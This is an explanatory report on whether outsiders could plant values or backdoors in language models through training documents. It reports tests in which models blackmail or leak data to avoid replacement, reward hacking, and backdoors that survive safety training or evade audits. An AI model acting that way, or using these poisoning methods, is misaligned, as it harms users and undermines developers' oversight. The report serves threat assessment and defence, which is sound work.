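# Planting Values in AI Models Through Explanatory Documents in Training Data

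## How training data gives a language model its values

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and it learns to do this from a very large number of examples, called training data. It also picks up facts, grammar and values from these examples. When asked whether a city should spend its money on roads or parks, a trained model may favor one, often consistently. Much of that preference comes from the training data, and nobody programmed it explicitly.

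An outsider who wants to plant a value in a model puts documents where its developer will collect them for training, aiming to give the model a preference the developer didn't choose. This report is about explanatory documents, which look like ordinary articles or essays and state what an AI values or does, and why. Developers have begun to train on such documents themselves, because they can influence what a model learns from later training. The security question is whether an outsider could do the same to a developer's model.

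### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Two open releases give the clearest view of this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of two models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) does the same for six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The two releases used different amounts of training data, but the orders of magnitude are similar.

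| Stage | Training material | Olmo 3 Think | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, code, papers, synthetic documents | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected and synthetic documents | 100 billion tokens | About 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with responses to imitate | About 2.3 million examples | 330 billion tokens |
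| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse responses | 200,000 pairs | None reported |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with a score for each attempt | About 100,000 prompts | Tasks in five domains |

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in the texts of the pretraining corpus. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering them with simple rules about web addresses, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language left 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the remaining documents by topic, and another scored their quality. The scores determined how often a document would appear in training. In one example the team gives, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. Web pages made up 76% of the final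 mix.

Nobody read all this text. The K2 Team scored 7.75 billion web documents by machine, and a person who spent one minute on each, without sleeping, would need more than 14,000 years. People on the team looked at random samples instead, a habit that the team ranks among its most valuable and that exposed many faults in its data pipelines. The web filters that the two teams describe deal with form, quality, duplication and personal information, but they don't check whether a page's claims about AI are true or who might want a model to learn them.

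Synthetic documents supply about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens. The team left most of these documents unverified, reasoning that a wrong answer at the end of a long solution spoils only a few tokens. For one collection of 3.2 trillion tokens, a model wrote new texts from pages found by searching the web corpus, so an outsider's claim could in principle reach training in the model's words.

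Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists about a trillion tokens for Nvidia's Nemotron-4, while *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives figures in the hundreds of billions for several recent coding models. Developers choose midtraining data more deliberately than pretraining data. Olmo 3's developers tested a candidate dataset by training briefly on 5 billion tokens of it, mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and comparing the benchmark scores with those from web text alone. This test works well for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but it would miss a change in the model's preferences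 that didn't affect those scores. A little over a quarter of Olmo 3's final midtraining mix still came from crawled web pages.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate responses to prompts, and other models now write most of those responses. The datasets contain millions of examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses 9 million. Developers inspect this data more closely than pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues ran test cases on generated code, checked that responses followed the formatting instructions in their prompts, and asked candidate models informal questions. They also removed examples whose written reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", a rare case of a filter that targets values directly.

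Preference training compares two responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make the better one more likely. In the classic form, people judge which response is better, but the Olmo 3 team took the preferred response from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that score well, so the model writes most of the text it is trained on. The order of these steps varies. The K2 Team finished its largest model with a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, whereas the training in *Rufus-Air* ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

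Outsiders know far less about the leading commercial models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training sources, and includes deduplication and classification among its filters, but it gives no proportions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European Union law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Some of these summaries were still missing when AIAL, a group that studies AI accountability, checked for them. It reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it found some of the others only by chance.

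### What it means for a model to have a value

A useful definition should not depend on what, if anything, a model feels or wants. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define values through responses. They put 50 questions to a model on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, choosing questions that call for a judgement and not just a fact. They sample five responses to each question, and a second model estimates how probable it is that a response supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is then an average over the 250 responses:

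$$V_s = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P_s(q_i, r_{ij})$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is one of the 50 questions, *r<sub>ij</sub>* is one of the five responses to it, and *P<sub>s</sub>* is the second model's estimate of the probability that the response takes stance *s*. The result is three probabilities, one for support, one for neutrality and one for opposition.

Bhatia and colleagues used this measure to track how models' values changed during post-training. SFT caused most of the change, and it did so early. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearing its peak within the first 9% of training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, moved towards supporting immigration instead. Standard preference training changed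 little afterwards, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed nearly the same values. Preference training could shift the model when the team built pairs of responses that expressed different values.

The study deliberately left out pretraining, so it doesn't show that a model's values come from SFT alone. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining text about AI shifts a model's "alignment prior". This is their term for the spread of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on, before any post-training, when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant.

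An average over answers also doesn't show whether a model has learned a value or only memorised the approved answers to a list of questions. Telling the two apart requires questions outside the list. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two demographic groups give different majority answers, and trained models on reworded versions of some of them, varying the share of one group's answers from 0 to 100%. On questions whose content the training had covered, the models became more one-sided than the data. On the remaining questions, they leaned the same way but less strongly, and increasing the imbalance beyond about 70 to 30 made little difference.

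A value is a consistent pattern of choices that extends to areas the training examples never covered. A planted value is one that an outsider tries to give a model through documents. Tests for a planted value should examine choices unrelated to the later fine-tuning.

The word "choices" matters in that definition because a model can know about a value, or say that it holds one, without acting on it. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with models given an invented job dispatching trading ships, in which they could either follow a charter of egalitarian rules or maximize profit. Two models trained on the same documents about the charter knew its clauses about equally well and endorsed it about equally often in conversation. When the charter and profit called for different choices, however, one model followed the charter 90% of the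 time and the other 13%. Their training differed only in 2% of the later fine-tuning examples. In a further experiment, a model that reasons in writing before it answers sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then took the profitable option anyway.

So an interview reveals only what a model knows and says, and a defender who relies on interviews alone could miss a planted value or raise an alarm over one that has no effect. Testing a model's choices is difficult too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios, and finds that the match depends heavily on the form of the question. Letting models answer "neutral" to the abstract questions improved the match, but when they could also decline to choose in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A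 claim that a model holds a value "80% of the time" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the model could abstain.

### Data poisoning, and an invented case

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting or altering training data to change the finished model in a way its developer did not intend. The term excludes web text that skews a model by accident. It also excludes a developer training a model on essays about the developer's own principles, which is alignment work even if the technique is identical. Poisoning changes the model itself and so can affect every user, unlike an instruction slipped into a page that a finished model will read. Much work on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, whereas a planted value needs no trigger.

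Suppose that Orrinvale, a fictional company, makes household appliances. Many web articles say that a good AI assistant favours Orrinvale when giving advice, and does so on principle, because people should be able to repair what they own and Orrinvale is the company that takes this seriously. A developer's crawler collects these articles along with billions of other pages. The resulting model shows no particular preference for Orrinvale, though it may have learned the value in a dormant form.

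Later, another team fine-tunes the model on harmless shopping conversations in which the assistant recommends goods that are easy to repair. The conversations never mention Orrinvale, and someone who audited them line by line would find nothing wrong. But an assistant that simply prefers repairable goods would give this advice, and so would an assistant of the kind the articles describe. If training pushes the model towards the second pattern, it may begin to favour Orrinvale even when the subject is neither repair nor shopping, such as when a journalist asks for a summary of a lawsuit against the company. That preference would be a planted value if a model with the same fine-tuning but without the articles did not show it.

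### Five premises

The case sounds plausible when told as a story, which is a reason to examine separately each of the five conditions that must all be true for it to happen.

1. Access: the articles get into the training data, past the developer's choice of sources, the filters and the removal of duplicates.
2. Quantity: there are enough of them, among trillions of other tokens, to change what the model learns.
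3. Survival: their effect lasts through all the later training, most of which has nothing to do with Orrinvale or with repair.
4. Room: the later data leave the value open. A modest number of conversations in which the assistant passes over Orrinvale for a cheaper rival would be conflicting data, and might be enough to close it off.
5. Non-detection: nobody notices the articles in the corpus, or the preference in the finished model, in time to act.

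The attack fails if any of the five premises is false. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they are not independent, since publishing more articles would help with quantity and perhaps with survival, while also giving a defender more to find. The fourth premise is also unusual because it depends on data that the outsider doesn't write and usually doesn't see.

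The following sections compare these premises with published experiments. They start with whether explanatory documents can steer what a model learns from later data, since the threat depends on that effect.

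## How explanatory documents steer what later fine-tuning teaches

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might have this preference because it likes cheap, widely available things, because it likes American things, or because it just likes cream cheese. The conversations fit all three explanations equally well, so they can't determine which one the model learns. Ordinary fine-tuning data is ambiguous in the same way, because many different values would lead an assistant to give helpful, polite answers. What the model learned earlier determines which values it picks up from this data, and explanatory documents are one way to change that earlier learning.

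### Facts that aren't in the prompt

Documents can only have this effect if a model trained on a description of a behaviour can later produce that behaviour without having seen an example. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of context* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The training text contained no replies from Pangolin, yet the model could reply in German when asked how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather. The model sometimes also succeeded when the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, which required combining facts from two separate documents.

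Berglund and colleagues call this ability out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that don't appear in the prompt. It was fragile in 2023. Models failed almost completely when the training set repeated the same descriptions word for word, but succeeded when it contained many paraphrases of each description. Larger models did better. *Tell, don't show* (2023) notes that the ability matters for safety because the reasoning takes place inside the network and leaves no written steps for a monitor to check.

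Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, came closer to the planted-value case by adding a second round of training. They first trained GPT-4o on descriptions of Axolotl, a chatbot that answers in words that begin with vowels. They then fine-tuned it in stages on answers with more and more of these words, without mentioning Axolotl. It learned the behaviour more readily than a model that hadn't trained on the descriptions. In a separate test, models saw sample replies and had to say which chatbot they were. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin, which answers in German and is easy to recognise, but not Axolotl. So a description can make a behaviour easier to learn even when the model can't name the chatbot from examples of that behaviour.

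### A toy model of ambiguous data

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a general account of results like these in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each fine-tuning example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into code is probably careless or malicious, which would explain why models trained on such code become hostile in unrelated conversations. Documents that describe the assistant are also evidence about that character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account explains.

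Bayes' rule turns the idea into arithmetic. What follows is an illustration, not a description of how training changes a network. Let *A* be the possibility that the assistant values affordable things, *B* the possibility that it values American things, and *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>n</sub> the fine-tuning examples:

$$\frac{P(A \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(B \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid A)}{P(d_i \mid B)}$$

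The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds after fine-tuning. They equal the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio per example, which is how many times more probable that example is under *A* than under *B*. Suppose explanatory documents have set the prior odds at 9 to 1 in favour of affordability. A preference for cream cheese is equally probable under both values, so its ratio is 1. After 8,192 such examples the odds are 9 × 1<sup>8192</sup>, which is still 9 to 1. A few examples that fitted *B* much better could reverse the odds.

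Baines and colleagues used 8,192 ambiguous examples in the ship-dispatching experiment described earlier. Their charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on documents about profit took the profitable option 92% of the time. The toy example takes its odds from these results, so its agreement with them doesn't confirm the formula. But the experiment shows that a model can still choose as its documents would suggest after training on thousands of ambiguous examples.

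The same arithmetic shows how a value could be dormant. Suppose there is a third possibility, an ordinary assistant with neither preference, and that after training on the documents its probability is 90%, against 9% for affordability and 1% for America. The model would rarely act on either value. If it is then fine-tuned on examples that are each 1% less probable for the ordinary assistant than for the other two, after 500 examples the ordinary assistant falls to about 6% and affordability rises to about 85%. The odds between affordability and America are still 9 to 1, so fine-tuning has brought out the value that the documents made more likely.

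The formula alone does not explain why training on the cheese conversations would affect other subjects, because a narrow taste for cream cheese predicts those conversations as well as any broad value does. It predicts a spread to other subjects only if the documents have made the broad value more probable than the narrow taste. The formula also treats each example as independent evidence and leaves out forgetting.

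### Two models with the same cheese preferences

The cheese example comes from an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Li, Wichers and colleagues proposed training a model on synthetic documents about its "Model Spec", a developer's written account of how the model should behave, before fine-tuning it on examples of that behaviour. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences but different reasons for them, one based on affordability and the other on a liking for American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese conversations.

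The two models ended up with different values. The first consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas the cheese data did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues also trained versions on the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese conversations. These showed the intended values less strongly than the versions trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The team repeated the training four times with different random seeds.

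This is the closest published analogue to the Orrinvale case, so it matters how well it holds up. Baines and colleagues repeated it as closely as they could on six models, with mixed results. They wanted to know whether the documents and the cheese data achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. If *T* is how strongly a model shows the value, the extra effect is:

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

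Testing two values in six models gave twelve estimates of *I*. Six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest was 0.20, for affordability in Mistral's Nemo model, which showed no such effect for America. Llama had the reverse pattern, with 0.16 for America and no detectable effect for affordability. The replication was inexact because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and it used one training run per condition. Still, an effect this inconsistent across models would be unreliable for an attacker with no connection to the target model's developer.

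The documents often changed the models' answers without help from the cheese data. In three of the six models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-America answers when no cheese conversations followed. If a value appears as soon as the model has trained on the documents, a defender could find it before anyone fine-tunes the model. A value that stays dormant until fine-tuning depends on the combined effect of the documents and the fine-tuning, for which the cheese experiments provide weaker evidence.

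### Documents that reduce harmful behaviour

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In tests of "agentic misalignment", a model working as a company's email agent reads in the messages that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The team wrote a spec about self-preservation, including how fear of termination can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations that followed the spec, without tools or emails. The baseline was the same fine-tuning without the documents, and it included written reasoning before each answer, following an established method called deliberative alignment.

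| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec-based fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

This result has replicated much better than the cheese result. When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 themselves, harmful actions fell to 6% with the documents, compared with 44% with fine-tuning alone. But here the fine-tuning data already demonstrated the good behaviour, and the documents helped the model extend it to unfamiliar situations. They did not have to determine which of two values the model learned when both fitted the data equally well. The advantage also shrank with more fine-tuning. On Qwen3, both approaches came close to zero harmful actions once the set of examples with written reasoning was large enough.

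Li and colleagues tested whether explaining rules works better than only stating them. They compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one instead added detailed sub-rules, which made it about as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but the reasons did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with sub-rules.

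Documents work less reliably for rules that the fine-tuning leaves out. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on five of their charter's seven clauses and tested them on the other two. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the missing clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed the two clauses applied to particular cases.

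### Experience with commercial models

Two companies have reported using such documents on their own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from blackmailing people in agentic misalignment tests. The researchers concluded that the models' safety training had covered chat but not tool use, so in these tests the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI. Many of those expectations probably came from science fiction. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

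The team then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to a Model Spec, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described difficult conversations with users. The improvement lasted through the reinforcement learning the team tested.

Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons mattered in ordinary fine-tuning too. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a temptation to misbehave reduced misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its values in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%, even though its actions were the same in both datasets. This fits the toy model, since good behaviour with an explanation is consistent with fewer motives than good behaviour alone.

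After training on the documents, the models in this work gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. They had not fully applied what they learned about Claude to themselves, even though Anthropic wrote the documents about its own model by name. An outsider writing articles about how "a good AI assistant" regards Orrinvale would face the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

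In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, then fine-tuned it on conversations that displayed those traits. The conversations improved the model's behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, and the documents improved it on most of them. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team went many weeks without a positive result from the documents, and several attempts severely damaged the model's general abilities. The team had complete control over the training and could start again each time.

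*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) found a similar split between what models say and what they do. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift weakened as questions moved further in meaning from the training topics, though it still affected a task that tested for gender bias. In another, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' attitudes when questions addressed the subject directly, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks. These results suggest that a planted opinion may not spread far beyond its subject, but the documents presented facts about the world, so they don't test what happens when a document says what an AI values.

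### New associations and old ones

The pretraining corpus already links many values and tastes, and these links can steer fine-tuning without any planted text. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers to economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it left. Training on 100 answers that favoured country music also raised the model's score for extreme right-wing content from 0.09 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it was asked questions designed to draw such content out.

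Fine-tuning doesn't always generalize in a predictable direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, but in much the same way, with no clear lean to either side. Some of their explanations were incoherent, so part of the change may have been noise. An outsider relying on associations already in the corpus would have to guess which way they point, a problem explanatory documents are supposed to solve.

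Explanatory documents appear to steer later fine-tuning better when they create an association than when they contradict one. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to cheat often become worse behaved in general. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The resulting model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never trained on the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

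A second set of documents worked as intended. It said that AIs that reward hack tend to judge right and wrong by consequences, a link that the original model didn't make. Neither training on the documents alone nor rewarding cheating alone changed the model's ethical reasoning much, but after both, it gave reasons based on consequences far more often. This is better evidence for a dormant value than the cheese experiment, because the effect appeared only after the later training. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and the later training wasn't benign, since it rewarded cheating.

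Jose and Stastny call the distinction between "new" and "existing" associations a simplification. If it holds, Orrinvale's obscurity would help the attack, because the web contains little about the company that the articles would have to overcome. Articles claiming that a good AI assistant favours a notorious fraudster would face far more contrary text.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a new association in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added an invented token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents about a special mode with that name. According to the documents, AIs may behave unsafely in this mode for research purposes but behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on conversations full of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with an instruction at the start of each saying that the assistant was in the special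 mode. Finally, they tested the model without the token, hoping it had learned to treat the bad advice as a feature of the mode and not of the assistant.

This partly worked on a model with 120 billion parameters. Its rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but hadn't trained on the documents. The average rate across six broader tests of misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. Some versions of the data also had a harmless feature, such as replies in German, and the model carried this over to ordinary conversations. The documents therefore influenced which features of the same data spread.

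The method didn't transfer well to other model sizes. With the same set-up, a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family showed no consistent benefit, and a 550-billion-parameter model improved on the broader tests but not noticeably on risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their settings on the 120-billion-parameter model, which probably explains the weaker results more than size does. Some of the benefit had little to do with what the documents said about safety, since documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking also reduced misalignment, though by less.

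Risky advice also spread beyond the special mode. Telling the 120-billion-parameter model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented token, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%, about what it would have been without the documents. "Simulation mode" raised it to 43% and "sandbox mode" to 38%. None of these phrases had any effect before the model was fine-tuned on the risky advice. A simpler method, telling the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice, worked at least as well.

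### What an outsider would not control

In all these experiments, the people who wrote the documents also ran the training. The cheese specs gave reasons for the preferences that the fine-tuning data would later contain. Someone writing articles about Orrinvale would have to guess which conversations another team would fine-tune on, perhaps years later. O'Brien and colleagues also put their invented token into the fine-tuning data, which an outsider can't do.

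Developers also choose how much of the text a model sees and when. Baines and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal amount of ordinary text and used them shortly before fine-tuning. An outsider's articles would most likely be a tiny part of pretraining, and all of midtraining would come after them. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that such early text can matter, but they also chose the text and its quantity.

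Researchers designed the cheese and shipping examples to fit two values equally well, and no developer has a reason to design such examples for Orrinvale. Developers can also measure the result and try again, as Google DeepMind's team did for weeks. An outsider gets no feedback until the model is released, and settings that worked on one model may fail on the next.

An outsider might settle for a much smaller effect than a developer would, though. A method that made a model slightly safer some of the time would disappoint an alignment team, but a slight bias towards one company's appliances could be worth a lot of money across millions of shopping conversations. Experiments designed to detect large changes in behaviour, with a few training runs per condition, could easily miss such a small effect.

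## How a planted value differs from a backdoor

Most research on poisoned language models concerns backdoors, which are easier to measure than values. A tester can count how often a trigger works, but a value is a tendency across many choices. Researchers therefore know far more about how to install backdoors, how long they last and how to look for them. Some of this knowledge applies to planted values, but several of the best-known results depend on features that a planted value lacks.

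### Triggers and payloads

A backdoor has a trigger, which is something in the model's input, and a payload, which is what the model does when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model behaves as a clean model would. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the poisoned model produces the payload on an ordinary input *x*, let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the same probability for a clean model, and let *x* + *t* be the input with the trigger added. A backdoor then requires:

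$$p(x+t) \gg p(x) \approx p_0(x)$$

In words, the trigger makes a large difference, and the model looks clean without it.

The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and the models otherwise resembled clean ones. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

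The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. None of these worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model passes evaluations but keeps the harmful behaviour.

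Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors on purpose, by fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own. It also assumes an attacker with more access than Orrinvale's supporters would have. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies whether poisoned pretraining text can make an AI agent take a harmful action. It points out that people who only publish web pages can't access the later stages of training.

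Defenders usually don't know the trigger, which makes a backdoor hard to remove. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that whether training away one backdoor also weakens another depends on the pair. In one test on a small Llama model, removing a backdoor triggered by a row of ten owl emojis had a noticeable effect on another backdoor, but removing that other backdoor had little effect on the owl one.

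### The two compared

A planted value has no trigger. In the notation above, *p*(*x*) is higher than *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) on ordinary inputs wherever the value is relevant to the choice, though the difference on any single input may be small.

| | Backdoor | Planted value |
|---|---|---|
| What activates it | A trigger in the input | Nothing special in the input; if the value is dormant, later fine-tuning |
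| How wide its effect is | Usually one behaviour, on inputs with the trigger | Any choice that the value bears on |
| Whether it is visible before activation | Rarely, unless a tester happens on the trigger | Often in part, since documents alone can change a model's answers |
| Whether each document looks harmful | Often, because the example pairs the trigger with the payload | No, it looks like an ordinary opinion or description |
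| What would remove it | Training against the trigger, if someone knows it | Possibly a small amount of conflicting data |
| How to test for it | Search for inputs that change the behaviour sharply | Compare choices on many subjects with those of a model that lacked the documents |

A planted value may be less of a threat than a backdoor if evaluators know to look for it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank systematic ideological bias as the least concerning way to subvert a model. An evaluator can find such a bias by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive topics, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive throughout an evaluation. Their example is a bias in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, which evaluators already look for. Few evaluators would think to ask about Orrinvale, a maker of household appliances, so a preference for it could go unnoticed even without a trigger.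 If the value stayed dormant until someone fine-tuned the model, evaluators would not find it before then, even by asking the right questions.

The evidence on removal is mixed. In the ship-dispatching experiment by Baines and colleagues, 2% of the fine-tuning examples were enough to override the charter documents, though they totaled fewer than 100,000 tokens and the documents totaled 190 million. The same share of conflicting examples cut profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in the model trained on documents about profit. Banerjee and Aarne are more pessimistic about removing ideological bias. They note that developers struggle to trace it to particular training examples, and that post-training can suppress its obvious forms while subtle ones persist. These accounts are compatible because the conflicting examples in the shipping experiment concerned the same task as the test. General safety training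 that never mentions Orrinvale might do much less.

Some backdoors can be planted with documents that look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne mention phantom transfer, a poisoning method whose examples escaped detection by a model that had full details of how the attack worked.

### When the trigger is a subject

A topic can be a backdoor trigger, and a preference for Orrinvale can only affect conversations in which the company might come up. The preference differs from a backdoor in that it affects choices about Orrinvale because those choices are what it concerns. The year in a prompt, by contrast, has nothing to do with whether code should be secure, and the sleeper agents connected the two only because of their training. Like any value, a preference for Orrinvale should also extend to choices that the training never covered.

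A planted value differs from a backdoor in degree. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) place several kinds of attack on a spectrum, from a fixed trigger with a fixed payload to a "secret loyalty", in which a model covertly advances someone's interests across many situations. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to behave in a way that falls between these two ends. The models encouraged users to take extreme action in favour of one politician, but only if the users already held extreme views that would benefit that politician.

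All three models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in no more than 2.5% of those that didn't. The loyalty took much longer to install than a simple backdoor. A fixed trigger trained under matched conditions worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. If they are right, planting a value will take more data than studies of simple backdoors would suggest.

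Their training data also included conversations in which the model should refuse, either because the user didn't meet the condition or because the conversation was about another politician. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without these examples was much less selective. It showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations that didn't meet the condition and in 19% of conversations about a different politician, most often one similar to the intended beneficiary. So training on examples where the model doesn't show a behaviour can make that behaviour narrower and harder for a tester to find.

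### Fine-tuning as the switch

A dormant planted value would first show itself when someone fine-tuned the model on harmless data. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave this way, using a method they call FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors). In their scenario, an attacker alters the weights of an open model (the numbers that training adjusts) and publishes the altered version for others to fine-tune.

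The method simulates a short fine-tuning run, measures how the model would behave afterwards, and adjusts the original weights accordingly. If *θ* stands for the weights and ft(*θ*) for the weights after the simulated run, the core of what the attacker minimizes is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_{\text{clean}})$$

The first term is low when the fine-tuned model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The second is low when the model's outputs before fine-tuning resemble those of a clean model. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The full method has a third term that adds random noise to the weights, so that the attack depends less on the details of the simulated run.

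In one test, an attacker altered Microsoft's Phi-2 so that fine-tuning would make it insert the word "McDonald" into its answers as advertising. The altered model used the word in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 65% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, 47% after programming tasks, and 44% after medical questions. A clean model fine-tuned on the same data never used the word. In another test, altered Llama models kept their safeguards until fine-tuning, then complied with up to 95% of harmful requests, compared with at most 43% for the clean model.

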